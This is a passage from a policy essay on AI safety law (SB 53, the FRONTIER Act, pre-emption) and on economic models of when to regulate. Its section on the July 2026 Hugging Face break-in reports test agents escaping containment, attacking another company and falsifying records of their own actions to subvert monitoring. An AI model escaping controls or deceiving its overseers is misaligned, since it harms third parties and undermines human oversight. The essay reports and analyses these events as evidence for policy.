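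Whistleblower protection helps that evidence get out. SB 53 protects a safety researcher who tells the attorney general that agents keep escaping their tests, if the researcher has reasonable cause to think this creates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These protections don't extend to a designer who reports that a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves, because they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger the designer reports is not catastrophic in the legal sense. California's general whistleblower law might still protect the designer if the designer reports a suspected violation of another law.

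Legislators could easily make this rule serve both purposes by protecting anyone who works on an AI system and reports a serious danger from it. Newsom's panel recommended a narrower version that would cover contractors and former employees. New York, by contrast, dropped whistleblower protection from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

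Governments can also test models themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, has voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and biological and chemical weapons, according to the National Law Review (2026). Its cybersecurity work serves both purposes best, because the ability that lets a criminal break into a small business's computers today might later let someone attack a power grid. The office could also study discrimination, but it would need different data, especially on how employers and lenders use the software. Because the agreements are voluntary, a company with something to hide can decline to take part.

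### Limits on particular uses

Limits on specific uses of AI are the least likely to serve both purposes. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to distribute AI-generated intimate images of someone without consent. California's SB 947 protects workers from being fired by software alone, and another California law imposes a four-year ban on toys that contain chatbots. These may be good laws, but none would make an engineered pathogen or a loss of control over AI less likely.

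Europe is a partial exception, because its list of high-risk uses includes AI used in safety components of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. Human oversight there might prevent both a local power cut and a much larger failure. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Newsom's panel also proposed letting California cap the use of AI to design its own successors. That use concerns catastrophe almost exclusively. So limits on uses can address catastrophic risk, but legislators have to write them for that purpose.

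### Building models and using them

Pre-emption, the power of federal law to displace state law, could undo much of this. In June 2026, before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states would have kept their power over how people deploy and use the models.

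For catastrophic risk, this would have taken away most of what states do. A state can punish someone who uses a model to make a weapon, but by then it is too late, and the safeguards that might have stopped the person are added while the company builds the model. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with similar federal duties that state attorneys general could still enforce. The draft offered quite a lot in exchange. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, and the federal testing office would have received $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But the transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years too, unless Congress renewed them.

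The effect on present harms is less obvious, because they can come from how AI is built as well as how it is used. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on biased records and sells it to employers. Under the June draft, a state could have forbidden employers to rely on the tool, and SB 947 would probably have survived. But the state could not have required AI developers to check their training records for bias, because that regulates development. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that general civil rights and consumer laws would have stayed in force. However, the draft would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another law on marking AI-generated content. Tokson and his colleagues argued that both present and catastrophic dangers can enter at any stage of a system's life. If they are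 right, a ban on state rules about development leaves a gap in protection against both.

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills, and the pre-emption clause in the FRONTIER Act would block a different set of state laws. States could not impose their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risk. The clause's official summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it is meant to block. The clause would preserve general laws, rules on deployers and users, and laws that protect minors. SB 1119 would therefore be fairly safe from pre-emption, and the law on training data probably would be too. California could not adopt its panel's proposals for mandatory frontier audits and a 48-hour reporting deadline. The panel also wanted the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown. The summary of the clause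 doesn't mention shutdowns, so the courts might have to decide whether California could adopt that power.

Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft turned a floor on state legislation into a ceiling. Trahan now seems to agree, at least in part. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to displace only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. If Congress set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, for example, the rewritten version would let California adopt a 48-hour deadline but not keep its present 15-day one. The July version would allow neither deadline.

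Nothing has displaced the state frontier laws so far. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous, but by May 2026 the agencies had not finished identifying those laws. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. State laws also matter well outside the states that pass them. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

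### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026, in which agents escaped a test and attacked another company, shows how these duties work in practice. SB 53 and the EU's rules on general-purpose models were the only frontier laws in force at the time. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because it should produce evidence that later laws can rely on. The break-in is the sort of evidence Ziosi and colleagues had in mind.

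SB 53 placed four relevant duties on OpenAI:

- It had to publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan had to cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model would get around oversight.
- It had to send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- It could not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
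- It had to report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Only the last of these could have required OpenAI to tell the state about the break-in itself. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. One is access to or theft of a model's parameters that results in death or injury. Another is harm from an actual catastrophe, meaning a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The break-in was clearly neither. A third is loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt.

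The remaining kind, a model's deception of its developer, comes closer to applying. The deception counts if the model uses it to subvert controls or monitoring and this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit it. Some of OpenAI's agents had falsified records of their own actions during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception probably didn't apply. It is much harder to say whether the falsified records demonstrated a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, because the statute gives no way to measure the increase.

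State officials decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local (2026). That reading is defensible, though a bolder official could have argued the opposite under the deception clause. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

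The EU's rules would also have been hard to apply. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, so the company could argue that the exemption covered at least that one. The incident also caused no deaths and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, so it might not have counted as serious.

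The public learned about the break-in because OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also chose to let in the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how well it responded. An Illinois auditor will have a right to everything reasonably necessary for the audit and must assess the company's internal controls. But audits there are annual, so the auditor might arrive months after an incident.

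### Where to set the threshold

New York's and Illinois's laws would have made little difference if they had already been in force. Illinois uses the same injury condition as California, and New York amended its law to match California's more closely. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by contrast, counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone gets hurt, so the break-in would almost certainly have qualified.

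The bill's definition may be too broad, though. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If nobody was hurt, SB 53 may not have required any reports. The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control, so it might have required more than 80 from OpenAI alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts this burden and has its reviewers discard most reports, which seems better than letting companies decide which near misses matter. But this requires expert staff, which a state emergency office may not have.

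California has started to move in this direction. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to add loss-of-control incidents to the reporting rules. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also asked for SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That description closely matches the break-in and may be too narrow. A rule based on it could miss, for instance, agents that took over the developer's own computers and never touched anyone else's.

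### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His two claims rest on laws much older and more general than SB 53.

One such rule is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that the company misled the public by saying its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping.

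The other claim is public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK, he argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and its test environment had flaws.

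The deception claim looks easier to prove, since a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. The nuisance claim is more relevant to the wider dispute. Because the break-in did little damage, Bonta has to rely heavily on what similar testing might cause later, in effect asking the court to treat a present incident as evidence of future harm. The court will have to weigh that evidence as a legislature would, but with OpenAI's lawyers there to contest it.

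Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If the court counted each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack as one violation, the total would be $1.75 million per defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. An order to change how it tests models would matter far more. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on either claim.

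### Would a rule for present harms have helped?

Rules written specifically for discrimination or for chatbots would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI could have complied with them and still run the test the same way. An auditor under SB 1119 examines whether a companion chatbot is safe for children and has no reason to check whether a test environment is sealed. A bias check on a hiring tool's training data would have revealed nothing about agents that share messages during a hacking test. SB 947 would have kept a manager involved in dismissals at other companies.

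The Unfair Competition Law is a partial exception. It protects consumers and honest competitors against any kind of bad business practice, and it gave California grounds for a case when the state's frontier law did not require even a report. Florida had relied on a similar law, and on public nuisance, in its suit over ChatGPT. The same kinds of legal claim have therefore been used in cases of injured chatbot users and runaway agents. This is better evidence for complementarity than any of the AI-specific statutes provides, and it gives some support to the view that existing law can do more than legislators assume.

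But the Unfair Competition Law was already in force in July, and it did not stop OpenAI from running an insecure test. A victory for Bonta might make other companies more careful, but it might also make them say less about safety, since a company that promises nothing is harder to sue for deception. SB 53 limits how much large developers can withhold, because it requires them to publish a plan. The two laws are stronger together than either is alone, and Congress would be making a mistake if it replaced SB 53 with a weaker duty to publish. Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would leave general consumer law in place, so California could still bring a case like this one, but it might have fewer published promises to hold the company to.

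## When waiting costs more than acting

California began to consider a wider reporting rule only after the break-in at Hugging Face. The delay had little consequence this time because the agents did little damage. A government may waste money if it acts before it knows the facts, but waiting for them may leave it too late to prevent harm. Economists have studied this tradeoff since the 1970s, mostly in work on forests and the climate.

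### Keeping a choice open

Suppose a government owns a forest that it could clear for farmland. Farming would be worth 70 in this decade and 70 in the next (the numbers are invented). The standing forest is worth 20 in this decade. In the next, it will be worth 200 if biologists find valuable species there and nothing if they don't, with equal odds. If the government has to decide permanently today, clearing is worth 140 and preserving is worth an average of 120, so it clears the forest. But it could also keep the forest for a decade, see what the biologists find, and decide then. If they find valuable species, it keeps the forest and gets 220 in total. If they don't, it clears the land and gets 90. The average is 155, which is 15 more than it would get by clearing the forest today.

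That 15 is the option value of waiting, usually called quasi-option value in environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a version of it the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that it depends on three conditions: the outcome is uncertain, one of the choices is irreversible, and waiting teaches the decision-maker something. If nobody can resolve the uncertainty, waiting gains nothing. Even a government that cares only about average results, and not about avoiding risk, should keep the forest for now.

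The word "waiting" is misleading when this argument is applied to AI. A forest owner who waits leaves the forest standing, but while a government waits to regulate AI, companies keep building and releasing systems. A legislature that postpones a decision on open-weight models is more like an owner who lets loggers continue while deciding whether to protect the forest, because nobody can recall a model after its release. Option value therefore counts in favour of a rule on open-weight models.

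Rules can be hard to reverse too. A company cannot recover what it has spent on compliance, patients cannot recover the years in which a rule delayed a useful product, and a rule may outlast the need for it. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2018) traces how economists came to recognize this. Early papers concluded that the prospect of learning more should make people less willing to do irreversible damage to nature. Later ones pointed out that precaution has sunk costs of its own, which weigh against acting early. The OECD finds the same conflict in climate policy, where a government may regret either spending money it cannot get back or allowing warming it cannot undo.

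This conflict is more lopsided for AI, because a legislature can usually repeal a bad law, while a catastrophe can't be undone. But that asymmetry doesn't settle the matter, since the law's costs are almost certain and the catastrophe might never happen. Option value may also be small compared with ordinary uncertainties. When Bulte and colleagues estimated it for Costa Rica's forests in 2002, it justified some extra conservation, but the OECD reports that it mattered much less than basic questions about what the forests were worth.

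### A worked example

Suppose a legislature is considering AI safety rules and will learn for certain in one year whether a particular danger is real. The amounts below are invented and given in billions of dollars, and a dollar next year counts the same as a dollar today.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the danger is real | 0.1 |
| h | Yearly loss the rules would avert if the danger is real | 50 |
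| c | Yearly cost of the rules | 5 |
| b | Yearly benefit of the rules against present harms | 0 |
| d | Yearly net cost of the rules, c − b | 5 |
| k | Years needed to build the rules after proof arrives | 2 |
| n | Years that unneeded rules persist after the danger turns out not to be real | 4 |

If the legislature acts now, the rules are in force during the first year. They avert qh in harm on average and cost d, so the net gain that year is qh − d = 5 − 5 = 0.

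Then the answer arrives. If the danger is real, a legislature that waited needs another k years to build the rules, and in each of those years the one that acted early is better off by h − d. Allowing for the chance that this happens, the head start is worth qk(h − d), or 0.1 × 2 × 45 = 9. If the danger is not real, the legislature that acted early is stuck with rules it doesn't need for n more years. The average cost of that is (1 − q)nd, or 0.9 × 4 × 5 = 18. Acting now therefore gains

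qh − d + qk(h − d) − (1 − q)nd = 0 + 9 − 18 = −9.

Acting now loses $9 billion on average, so the legislature should wait, although changing a single number can reverse this result. The first year breaks even, so the decision depends on how long it takes to build rules that turn out to be needed and how long it takes to remove rules that aren't.

| Change | First year | Head start if the danger is real | Unneeded rules | Total |
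|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +9 | −18 | −9 |
| n falls from 4 to 1 | 0 | +9 | −4.5 | +4.5 |
| k rises from 2 to 5 | 0 | +22.5 | −18 | +4.5 |
| b rises from 0 to 3 | +3 | +9.6 | −7.2 | +5.4 |

A legislature can reduce n with a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. Early action then costs much less if the fear turns out to be mistaken. But the law may also expire while people still need it, a risk the example leaves out.

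A larger k means the government would take longer to respond to proof, perhaps because it has no experts on staff or because the bill would face years of negotiation. A slow legislature therefore gains more from a head start than a quick one, although it may also be slow to repeal its mistakes.

The last change adds present harms. If the rules also prevent $3 billion a year of fraud or injury, their net cost falls from $5 billion a year to $2 billion. Acting early means having the rules for an extra 4.8 years on average (the first year, plus 0.2 years for the case where the danger is real and 3.6 for the case where it isn't). Over those 4.8 years, the $3 billion annual benefit adds up to $14.4 billion, which is the whole difference between −$9 billion and +$5.4 billion. A benefit of a little under $1.9 billion a year would be enough to break even.

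The chance of danger stays at 10% throughout this calculation. Preventing fraud now offsets some of the cost of keeping the rules while the legislature finds out whether it needs them, even if the fraud is not evidence of future danger. This is the most defensible form of complementarity, and someone who thinks deepfakes have nothing to do with loss of control can accept it. But b, the present benefit, counts only if the rules deliver it. Most of the frontier laws passed so far do little for present victims, so their b is probably close to zero. If a separate law against fraud would prevent the same losses more cheaply, the legislature should pass that law, and b for the frontier rules goes back to zero.

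Evidence affects the decision by changing q. With the other numbers at their original values, acting now becomes the better choice once q passes about 16%. In the earlier example of an agent that broke out of a test, one observer's estimate of q rose from 10% to 18% and another's only to 12%. Acting now gains almost 4 at 18% but loses almost 6 at 12%, so two reasonable people can agree about every fact of an incident and still disagree about whether to legislate.

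The example favors the rules by assuming that they work. If they avert only half as much loss as expected, h falls to 25 and acting now loses money even with the $3 billion benefit. The example also assumes that proof comes on time. If it never comes, a legislature that waits for it will never act. A loss of $50 billion a year also differs from human extinction, which would happen once and leave nobody to learn from it.

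In the example, acting early means passing a finished bill, but a legislature could also start building the rules now and decide in a year whether to switch them on. If the rules take two years to build, they will be ready a year sooner than if the legislature had waited for proof. That year is worth 45 if the danger is real, or 4.5 on average, and if the danger isn't real, the legislature loses only the cost of preparing. This is far better than the −9 from acting at once, and it is the main attraction of if-then commitments. When the rules also bring $3 billion a year in benefits from reducing present harms, acting at once is slightly better, at 5.4 compared with 4.8 for preparing first.

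### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have since built fuller models of the same choice for AI, with different answers. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) asked how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In their model, the technology spreads from one sector to another. If a disaster strikes, the sectors already using the technology suffer damage in proportion to how capable it is, and some cannot switch back to the old one. They give the example of schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

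Society learns in this model simply because time passes. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the numerical example, the chance starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. By the model's formula, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, then add the others as the chance of a disaster falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

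If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly, because a faster-growing technology would do more damage in a disaster and because, when future gains are so large, a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Companies left to themselves would adopt it too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

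The weak point is the assumption that years without a catastrophe are evidence of low risk. This is reasonable for a technology whose dangers stay the same, but each new AI system may bring new ones. The assumption has a long history. *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher also assumed information would arrive with time, regardless of what anyone did to the forest.

Joshua Gans thinks that people often learn about a technology's harms only by using it. In his model, from *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), wider use in the first period makes it more likely that any harm comes to light before the second. This can reverse the advice to go slowly. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a system provides 1 of benefit a year, but if it is unsafe it also does 3 of damage, for a net loss of 2. A regulator puts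 the chance that it is unsafe at 35%. The expected result for a single year is a loss of 0.05, so without any learning the regulator should refuse. But if everyone uses the system for a year, the regulator finds out whether it is safe. If it is, which has a 65% chance, it provides another 1 in the second year. If not, the regulator withdraws it. The expected total over both years is a gain of 0.60.

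The result changes if nobody can withdraw the system. Full use then has a 35% chance of locking in a loss of 2 in the second year, and the expected total falls to −0.10. Using it in half of the economy is better, with a gain of 0.10, because this gives some warning while limiting the damage. Gans concludes that the case for delay depends heavily on whether a laboratory can find the harm without real use and whether the decision is reversible.

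For many present harms, Gans's assumption is the better one. Nobody could have found out in a laboratory how millions of teenagers would talk to a companion chatbot over several months. But Gans was explicitly concerned mainly with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. For a model that can help make a pathogen, the laboratory is a much better place to learn, because the first clear sign from real use might be an outbreak.

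### Liability after the harm

In a second model Gans asks what a government should do once one of two competing technologies has shown itself to be harmful. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares four measures and ranks them from worst to best:

1. A ban on research into the harmful technology stops anyone from improving it, but companies can go on using the existing version.
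2. A ban on adoption stops that use, but it also blocks an improved version whose benefits might outweigh the harm.
3. A tax equal to the harm keeps the improved version possible. It applies only to harm that people already know about.
4. Liability after the fact makes companies take account of harm that they merely suspect, because they expect to pay if the suspicion proves right.

Each measure does at least as well as the one before it, but this ranking depends on how large the harm is. Gans assumes that an improved version would be worth having despite its harm, and accepts that the case for a ban is stronger if the harm exceeds even the improved version's benefits. The harm from a catastrophe would exceed them. Liability is also weaker in practice than in the model, where both the user and the developer can be made to pay, because courts may hold only one of them responsible. The ranking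 is therefore a decent guide for harms such as bad advice from chatbots, but a poor one for harms from pathogens.

### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by scaling up a technology and by holding it steady for a time. Scaling up reveals the technology's effects but is irreversible, while holding it steady postpones the benefits. The company that decides how fast to scale may know more than the regulator, and it gains more from success or suffers less from harm than the public does.

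One recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself with the information it has. The cap stops the company from going faster. If the company chooses to go slower, it probably has a good reason, such as private evidence of a problem, and the public benefits from its caution. So whatever the company knows, the result is at least as good as the regulator could have achieved alone.

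Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst-case guarantee than this limit, and that it is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon halfway. The regulator's continued support matters politically because companies can lobby against a rule once the regulator no longer sees the point of it. The same kind of limit also works if the extra time is spent building institutions or safety measures.

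Amodei's proposed waiting period, which an agency could extend, is a rough version of such a limit. But the proof does not cover some difficulties the proposal would face. The model has one company, no rival abroad, and a regulator that can measure how far the technology has grown and enforce the cap perfectly.

### When extra time buys safety

Waiting is worth more if researchers use the time to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) studies a regulator who promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below a monthly ceiling and to keep progress from falling more than a year behind, so that a foreign rival cannot catch up. Whether anyone can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

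Gan's numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. The ceiling on risk is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without safety research, the final system's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. With every computer working on safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so they need about 17 months in all. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of permitted delay. But if safety research is less than about 0.57 times as productive as assumed, 30 months is too short, and no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the one-year limit on delay.

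The most promising policy in the model is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then resume development. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can then follow its original path with an eighth of its computers instead of half. It can keep using many of the rest for safety research. If that research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed, the policy keeps both promises and leaves at most an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose about 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

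Even if 75% is far too high, the value of a pause depends on what researchers do during it. Evidence about how quickly safety research reduces danger would help a regulator more than further argument about the starting probability.

### Why the economists disagree

The models differ less in their logic than in what they assume about learning and about the purpose of delay.

| Model | What reduces the uncertainty or danger | What follows | Where it fits AI badly |
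|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Years without a disaster | Adopt slowly, starting with the safest sectors | Quiet years are weak evidence about newer systems |
| Gans on learning | Real use | Adopt early if the decision is reversible | The first warning might be the catastrophe |
| Gans on liability | Real use | Make companies pay for harm afterwards | Harm may be greater than any company can pay |
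| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both time and use | Cap the speed and revise the cap | Rivals may be out of the regulator's reach |
| Gan | Safety research | Pause early and use the time for safety | Nobody knows how productive the research is |

The harm also differs from model to model. Where regulators can withdraw a product and compensate its victims, as they can for many present harms, Gans is right to advise allowing its use, monitoring it closely, and making the company pay for damage. Where a release is permanent or the first failure could be enormous, Acemoglu and Lensman's caution fits better, though for a different reason from theirs. Delay helps if researchers and officials use the time, not simply because time passes. A government could reasonably follow Gans for a homework chatbot and Acemoglu and Lensman for a model that designs proteins.

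### Worst cases

All of these models need disputed probabilities or similar estimates. Even Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator starts from an estimate of how likely the technology is to be dangerous. Tokson's maximin principle, which favours the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, avoids some of that dispute. The table illustrates the principle with the original version of the worked example, giving total costs in billions of dollars over the years in which the two policies differ.

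| Policy | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 15 | 25 |
| Wait for proof | 150 | 0 |

The worst result of acting now is a loss of 25, and the worst result of waiting is a loss of 150, so maximin favours acting. This holds whether the chance of danger, q, is 1% or 50%. On average, though, waiting was better by 9 when q was 10%. A legislature using maximin doesn't have to argue about q, but it ignores most of the information in q. Tokson accepts that regulation might be a mistake if the benefits lost to it probably outweigh the harm it prevents, and judging that requires probabilities.

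A more serious difficulty is that regulation has worst cases too. Suppose that rules on careful companies allow a careless rival to build the most dangerous system first, causing a loss of 200. That outcome belongs in the first row of the table, and including it makes maximin favour waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions would leave society dependent on a few models with shared flaws, which could also go in that row. Maximin gives an answer only after someone has decided which disasters to include.

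Some rules backfire in the worst case of Gan's scenario, where safety research turns out to be useless. Going at full speed then has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Rules that reserve most computing power for customers and safety work raise that to about 80%, because companies spend longer operating dangerous systems without getting any better at controlling them. If companies must instead do their research with older models, the chance is about 92%. A year's pause at the very start lowers the chance from 75% to about 70%, because the early systems are fairly harmless and the company then has enough computing power to pass through the dangerous stage faster. This assumes that the danger of each advance doesn't grow with speed, which Gan acknowledges may be wrong.

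So maximin doesn't support regulation in general. It is more useful for making supporters of a rule describe how the rule could make things worse, and opponents describe what happens if they are wrong about the danger.

### How fast the law moves and how fast AI moves

Lead time, called k in the worked example, is the delay between deciding that a rule is needed and having it in force. How much it matters depends on how much AI changes in the meantime. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The next table shows how much time horizons would grow at that rate over periods as long as some actual and proposed delays in AI law.

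| Delay | Months | Growth in time horizon at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps build its successor | 2 to 3 | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| Newsom's signature on SB 53 to the start of its duties | 3 | 1.8 times |
| Time the FRONTIER Act would allow for setting minimum requirements | 6 | About 3 times |
| Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to the start of SB 53 | 15 | About 18 times |
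| Postponement of the EU's rules for high-risk uses | 16 | About 22 times |

If models can manage eight-hour tasks today, 18-fold growth would let them manage tasks of about three and a half working weeks by the time legislators finish a rule they start now. The slowest rules take much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so its duties for high-risk uses will have taken more than six and a half years to take effect. METR's growth rate should not be extrapolated over a period that long, since it would give a factor of almost five million.

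A time horizon is also an imperfect measure of what AI can do at work, and it does not measure danger. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with clear right answers leave out the messiness of real jobs. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. This is a good reason to treat the factors in the table as upper estimates for everyday work, but it is less reassuring about hacking, where an attacker can often tell at once whether an attempt has succeeded.

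Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that forecast. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

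Rapid progress changes the result of the worked example, in which the yearly loss stayed at 50. If the possible loss instead doubles every year, to 100 in the second year and 200 in the third, and everything else stays the same, the head start is worth 29 instead of 9. Acting now then gains 11 instead of losing 9. This is the strongest argument against waiting for proof, and it holds even if the chance of danger does not increase.

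But a more capable AI is also more valuable, so holding it back costs more. If the cost of the rules also doubles every year, four years of unneeded rules cost so much that acting now loses 108. A sunset clause that removes unneeded rules after one year turns that loss into a gain of 18. Fast progress therefore makes both mistakes worse, which makes it more valuable to be able to change a rule quickly in either direction.

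Legislatures are poorly placed to make such changes themselves, but they can delegate them, as New York did to its financial regulator. An official can change a reporting threshold in months without a new statute. However, officials answer to voters less directly than legislators do, and companies may find them easier to influence. A narrow delegated power with an expiry date is probably still justified for a technology that can make a rule outdated within a year.

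## What happened when other technologies were regulated early or late

Officials have revised rules for a new technology quickly before. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) changed its guidelines for genetic engineering about every three months from December 1978. Histories like this show what rules cost in practice and whether anyone corrected them, while the economists' models have to make assumptions about both. The table covers both points for six rules.

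| Rule | What people knew | Harm already done | Cost of the rule | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, 1976 | Conjecture about dangerous new microbes | None | At most two or three years of research | Rapid relaxation from 1978 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | A theory and, from 1985, a hole over Antarctica | Thinner ozone | New chemicals for fridges, foams and sprays | Repeated tightening |
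| British asbestos rules, 1931 | Dust scarred workers' lungs | Illness and deaths among workers | Small beside the cost of delay | Very slow, with a full ban in 1999 |
| US drug safety law, 1938 | A solvent had poisoned patients | More than 100 deaths | A review of about seven months by the late 1950s | Congress added proof of efficacy in 1962 |
| US drug efficacy law, 1962 | Thalidomide caused birth defects | Thousands of injured babies, mostly in Europe | Fewer new drugs | Quicker approval for some urgent drugs from 1992 |
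| EU data protection law (GDPR), 2016 | Companies collected personal data widely | Loss of privacy | Fewer new apps | The European Commission proposed changes in 2025 |

### Rules before any harm

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have combined from different species. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from a virus that causes tumours. A colleague worried that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule this out, so he stopped the work. In 1974 he and other scientists called for a moratorium on such work, and everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most experiments under strict precautions.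 The National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines the following year.

The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from an ordinary microbiology laboratory to one where scientists worked through gloves in airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria. At the middle level of biological containment, only one in 100 million bacteria could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

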